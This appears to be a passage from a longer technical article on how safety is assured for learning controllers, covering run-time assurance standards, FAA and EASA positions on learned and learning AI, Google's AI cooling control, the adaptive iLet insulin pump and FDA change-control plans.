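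A recovery system's record with human pilots is weaker evidence of its safety with a learner, which may trigger it far more often. Suppose the recovery fails once in 10,000 activations. If a pilot triggers it once every 1,000 flying hours, it fails on average once in ten million hours. If a learner triggers it ten times an hour, it fails on average once every 1,000 hours. A pilot can also cancel a recovery, but a sandbox must not let the learner do so.

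### The ASTM pattern for bounding a complex function

The standards body ASTM International turned this arrangement into a general pattern in F3269, first published in 2017 for unmanned aircraft. The 2021 edition, F3269-21, covers aircraft systems more widely and is titled *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems Containing Complex Functions Using Run-Time Assurance*.

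A complex function, such as a learned controller, is one that engineers cannot fully verify by the usual methods. As in Simplex, a monitor and a switch can take control away from it, but there may be several recovery functions instead of one fallback. An input manager also checks the data before the other trusted components rely on them, to catch faults like the rover's overlong distance readings.

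A controller with several recovery functions can respond in stages. A drone that approaches the edge of its permitted area might first turn back, then land if turning fails, and finally stop its motors over empty ground. The designer has to show that each function can still work in the states where the previous one fails. For example, a parachute that needs 50 metres of height to open cannot be the last resort if the landing function may fail at 20 metres.

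The pattern doesn't settle whether a regulator will accept a learner inside it.

### What aviation regulators accept

Version I of the US Federal Aviation Administration's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* distinguishes "learned AI", which is static during operation, from "learning AI", which continues to change. Engineers can assure a learned system before it enters service. A manufacturer may collect flight data and train a better version, but each new version needs its own safety assurance, which limits how often the manufacturer can release one.

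Every update to a learning AI creates a new version, so nobody can qualify them all. The FAA therefore concludes that assurance has to cover the learning itself. It considers this a subject of continuing research and suggests that such systems may need new regulations, for example for active monitoring or repeated certification.

The agency is developing a certification route for frozen models but has no established one for models that learn in flight. The distinction depends on whether the model changes in flight, not on how engineers trained it. A policy trained by reinforcement learning in a simulator counts as learned AI once its parameters stop changing. A controller with two adaptive gains looks much easier to assure than a large network that changes every weight, yet both change in the operating environment. The roadmap does not specify how much this difference in scale should matter.

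One statement in the FAA's roadmap leaves room for sandboxes. It says that a system that continues to learn must have its assurance built into either the operating environment or the learning process. A trusted filter around the learner would be one way to attempt the first, and limits on the learner's updates would be one way to attempt the second. The roadmap does not list either as an accepted solution, but it recommends gaining experience where the risk is lower, including on experimental aircraft and small drones.

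Even learned AI doesn't fit easily into existing certification practice. Aviation engineers normally trace each aircraft requirement down to a software requirement, then check that the software meets it. The FAA notes that they can't do this with a neural network, because its thousands of weights do not correspond to individual requirements. Freezing the network stops it from changing, but engineers still need new ways to show that it is safe.

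In Europe, the formal rules are still at the proposal stage. On 10 November 2025, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, which proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act (EASA, 2026). According to 120magl's *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, an article on a drone-regulation website, these specifications exclude online learning and systems whose failure could be catastrophic.

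That account is a secondary summary, but it agrees with EASA's first machine-learning guidance, from 2021, which covered only models frozen at the time of approval. An adaptive controller like the one on NASA's F-15 would probably fall outside the proposed specifications on both counts. A trusted limiter might make the controller's failure less than catastrophic, but the network would still be learning online. The exclusion would prevent an applicant from using these specifications to show that such a controller is acceptable, but it would not ban research flights.

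EASA has also been extending its technical guidance. Issue 02 of its concept paper covered only machine learning, and EASA stated that the paper's objectives were not yet definitive guidance. Proposed Issue 03 followed on 3 June 2026, with comments due by 12 August. According to EASA (2026), it adds reinforcement learning and "advanced automation", in which a person may supervise remotely or not be present at all.

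Including reinforcement learning in the guidance does not by itself permit learning in flight, since training can finish before approval. Under the current documents, the accepted direction on both sides of the Atlantic is to fix a model before release and reassess it when it changes.

### Google's cooling plants

Cooling plants respond more slowly than aircraft and tolerate more error, so they are a natural place to try a learned controller. A large plant uses chillers, pumps and cooling towers to remove heat from a building. Conventional controllers keep each machine at a setpoint, such as a water temperature or pump speed. In DeepMind and Google's projects, the learned controller mainly chooses those setpoints and leaves the underlying fast control loops unchanged.

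In 2016, DeepMind reported a 40 per cent reduction in the energy used for cooling at a Google data centre. The software recommended actions and people carried them out. *Safety-First AI for Autonomous Data Centre Cooling and Industrial Control* (DeepMind, 2018) described a version that controlled the plant directly.

Every five minutes, the newer system sent readings from thousands of sensors to neural networks in the cloud. The networks predicted how different combinations of actions would affect energy use and the plant's condition. The system discarded low-confidence actions, then looked for the most efficient remaining action within the limits set by the data centre's operators.

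As a second check, the local control system compared the action chosen in the cloud with its own constraints before carrying it out. If the connection failed or an operator left AI control, the plant returned to its conventional rules. The local system can serve as both the last part of the safety filter and the fallback because it could already run the plant before anyone added a neural network.

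The energy savings rose from about 12 per cent when the system started to about 30 per cent after nine months. DeepMind deliberately kept the system within a narrower range than the plant could physically handle, which ruled out some of the possible saving. The percentages are relative to a historical baseline, so they depend on how well that baseline accounts for weather and changes in computing load. DeepMind's account includes no count of violated temperature limits.

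The improvement over nine months shows that later models benefited from data the plant had produced, but it doesn't show online learning. Periodic retraining is closer to a staged release, and an operator may get most of the benefit without updating the model after every action.

*Data Center Cooling Using Model-Predictive Control* (Lazic, Boutilier and colleagues, 2018) describes a controller that came closer to learning while it ran. It adjusted the fans and water valves that regulate the air on a server floor. It started with little information about the plant and learned a model from a few hours of exploration on the real floor, making small random changes to the controls within a range the researchers considered safe.

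These changes provided the persistent excitation that a steady plant lacks. The controller then used the learned model to plan several steps ahead and ran the cooling more efficiently than the existing controllers. Because the model was linear, a few hours of data were enough to estimate it. A large neural network would probably have needed much longer, or larger and riskier changes.

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes tests of the approach outside Google's own data centres. DeepMind and Google worked with Trane Technologies, which supplies building control systems, to run live experiments at two commercial sites. Energy use fell by about 9 per cent at one and 13 per cent at the other.

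The researchers had to learn largely from the conventional controller's records, which contain little data on settings it avoided. They also had difficulty satisfying constraints. A filter can enforce a limit on a pump's speed exactly, because the controller chooses the speed. A limit on water temperature is harder to enforce, because the temperature also depends on the weather and the building's occupants, and the model used to predict it may be inaccurate.

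The savings of 9 and 13 per cent are smaller than those for Google's data centres but may be more informative about ordinary buildings. A cooling plant can save energy by cooling less, so an operator should also check how often temperatures reached their limits, which neither percentage measures.

The main safeguard in data-centre cooling is that the chilled water warms slowly. In a plant with 100 cubic metres of chilled water and a heat load of one megawatt, the water warms by only about 0.7 degrees in five minutes if the chillers stop but the pumps keep running. A poor setpoint can therefore stay in place for a whole control interval without much harm. If the pumps stop, however, the stored water no longer reaches the servers, and the air around them can overheat within minutes. The local checks therefore need to be strictest on actions that remove this buffer, such as stopping the pumps.

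### An insulin pump that adapts in use

The iLet Bionic Pancreas, made by Beta Bionics, adapts while it treats a patient. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared it in May 2023 for people aged six and over with type 1 diabetes, whose bodies make little or no insulin. A sensor under the skin measures glucose, and the device calculates a new dose every five minutes.

Most insulin pumps need a clinician to set background insulin rates and the amount of insulin for each gram of carbohydrate. The iLet instead starts from the user's body weight and adjusts its background doses, corrections for high glucose and meal doses according to how the user's glucose responds. The user tells the device whether a meal is breakfast, lunch or dinner and whether it is usual in size, larger or smaller. If glucose keeps rising too far after usual-sized breakfasts, the device gives more insulin for later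 ones.

The insulin device's method is closer to adaptive control than to reinforcement learning. It learns from the variation that meals, sleep and exercise already provide, rather than from random doses, which would be hard to justify with insulin.

The user can do little to widen the bounds. The user can choose from three glucose targets, of about 6.1, 6.7 and 7.2 millimoles per litre, but cannot set background rates or carbohydrate ratios. If the glucose sensor stops working, the device can continue for a limited time using the background doses it has learned and glucose readings that the user enters from finger-prick tests. If the pump fails, the user has to switch to injections or another pump.

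The Bionic Pancreas Research Group (2022) tested the device in *Multicenter, Randomized Trial of a Bionic Pancreas in Type 1 Diabetes*. For 13 weeks, 219 people used the iLet and 107 continued with their usual treatment and a glucose sensor. The main measure was HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average glucose over the previous two to three months. It fell from 7.9 to 7.3 per cent with the device and stayed at 7.7 per cent with usual treatment. After adjustment, the difference was half a percentage point.

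Both groups spent about the same share of time with glucose below 3.0 millimoles per litre. Severe low-glucose events, in which someone needs another person's help, occurred 17.7 times per 100 person-years with the iLet and 10.8 times with usual treatment. In groups of this size over 13 weeks, that is about ten events with the iLet and three with usual treatment. Chance could easily produce this difference, but the trial was too small to rule out a meaningful increase.

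The trial tested the whole product, including its simple meal announcements and automatic dosing. It did not compare the iLet with a version that stopped adapting after a set period, such as two weeks. The result is therefore good evidence that the iLet can control glucose better than usual care, but it does not directly show how much of the benefit comes from continued adaptation.

One hazard for any such learner is a blocked or detached infusion set, the thin tube that carries insulin under the skin. The pump records a dose that the body never receives, so the glucose readings look as though the user has become resistant to insulin. If the algorithm responds by increasing all future doses by 20 per cent, the next full dose after the user replaces the tube will be too large. The tank's worn pump and unmeasured leak were hard to tell apart in the same way, but here the learner can't safely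 test the explanations with a large dose. It needs a separate way to detect delivery faults, or a limit on how much one day's readings can change its settings.

Other products adapt at longer intervals. Omnipod 5, which delivers insulin from a disposable pod worn on the skin, updates its estimate of the user's daily needs each time the user changes the pod, normally about every three days. The longer interval makes the system slower to respond to a sudden change but gives each update more data.

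### How the FDA treats a changing algorithm

For an insulin controller like the iLet, the FDA reviews the rule that adapts the doses. The doses may differ between two users, or between two weeks for the same user, without a new application, because the algorithm is still doing what the agency cleared it to do. US regulations class such software as an interoperable automated glycemic controller (21 CFR 862.1356) and set special requirements for its testing, clinical evidence and connection to other devices.

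A manufacturer that changes the adaptation rule itself, for example to alter how quickly doses can rise, may need a new clearance. Since 2022, US law has allowed manufacturers to include a predetermined change control plan in a device's application. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it covers without another application.

The FDA explains the procedure in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan for Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, which it finalised in December 2024 and reissued in August 2025. A plan has to describe the intended changes, the method for developing and testing them, and their expected benefits and risks. Changes can apply to every device or only to some, and software may make them automatically. The plans are based on binding law, although the guidance itself is not legally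 binding.

For an insulin pump, a plan might allow the manufacturer to replace a meal-dose model if the new one passes specified tests on stored patient data. It might also set a maximum dose for all versions, so that a release that raised the maximum would fall outside the plan. This resembles the staged updates described earlier, with the regulator agreeing to the tests before the manufacturer knows the results.

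The FDA can review an adaptation rule partly because a clinical trial can test the controller as it learns. By the end of the iLet trial, each of the 219 participants had in effect used a differently adjusted controller, so the spread in their results includes some of the variation that learning introduces. A comparable test is impossible for the worst failures in aviation, because the permitted failure rate is far too low to measure in a trial.

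### Time to harm, resting states and control of the bounds

These differences largely explain why adaptive insulin delivery reached the market while adaptive flight control remained experimental. The table compares a learner in each setting and lists how long a serious error typically takes to cause harm.

| | Flight control | Cooling plant | Insulin delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time from error to harm | Seconds or less | Usually minutes to hours | Tens of minutes to hours |
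| Safe resting state | None in the air | Conventional cooling at cautious setpoints | Pausing insulin, for a short time |
| Who may widen the bounds | Manufacturer, with the regulator's approval | Plant operator, within equipment limits | Manufacturer, within FDA clearance or an authorised plan |

The first row largely determines whether a person can serve as the fallback. A plant operator can notice a warming server hall and take over. An insulin user can respond to an alarm by eating sugar, but may sleep through it. An unstable aircraft may be lost before the pilot understands what went wrong, so the trusted fallback has to be automatic.

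The resting state matters because the effects of some errors continue after the learner stops controlling the system. Returning a cooling plant to its old rules stops the bad decisions, and normal cooling then removes the excess heat. When an insulin pump stops, the insulin it has already delivered stays active in the body for several hours. Leaving the pump stopped is also dangerous, because without insulin a person with type 1 diabetes can develop ketoacidosis, a life-threatening build-up of acids in the blood. An insulin controller therefore has to avoid both too much and too little intervention, whereas a cooling plant can usually run colder than necessary, which raises the electricity bill.

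Control of the safety bounds is loosest in cooling, where the company that saves money by running a server hall warmer may also decide how warm it can get. This is a reasonable business choice if an overheated server harms only that company. It is less reasonable when the same plant cools a hospital, where the people responsible for patients should have to agree before anyone relaxes a limit to save energy.
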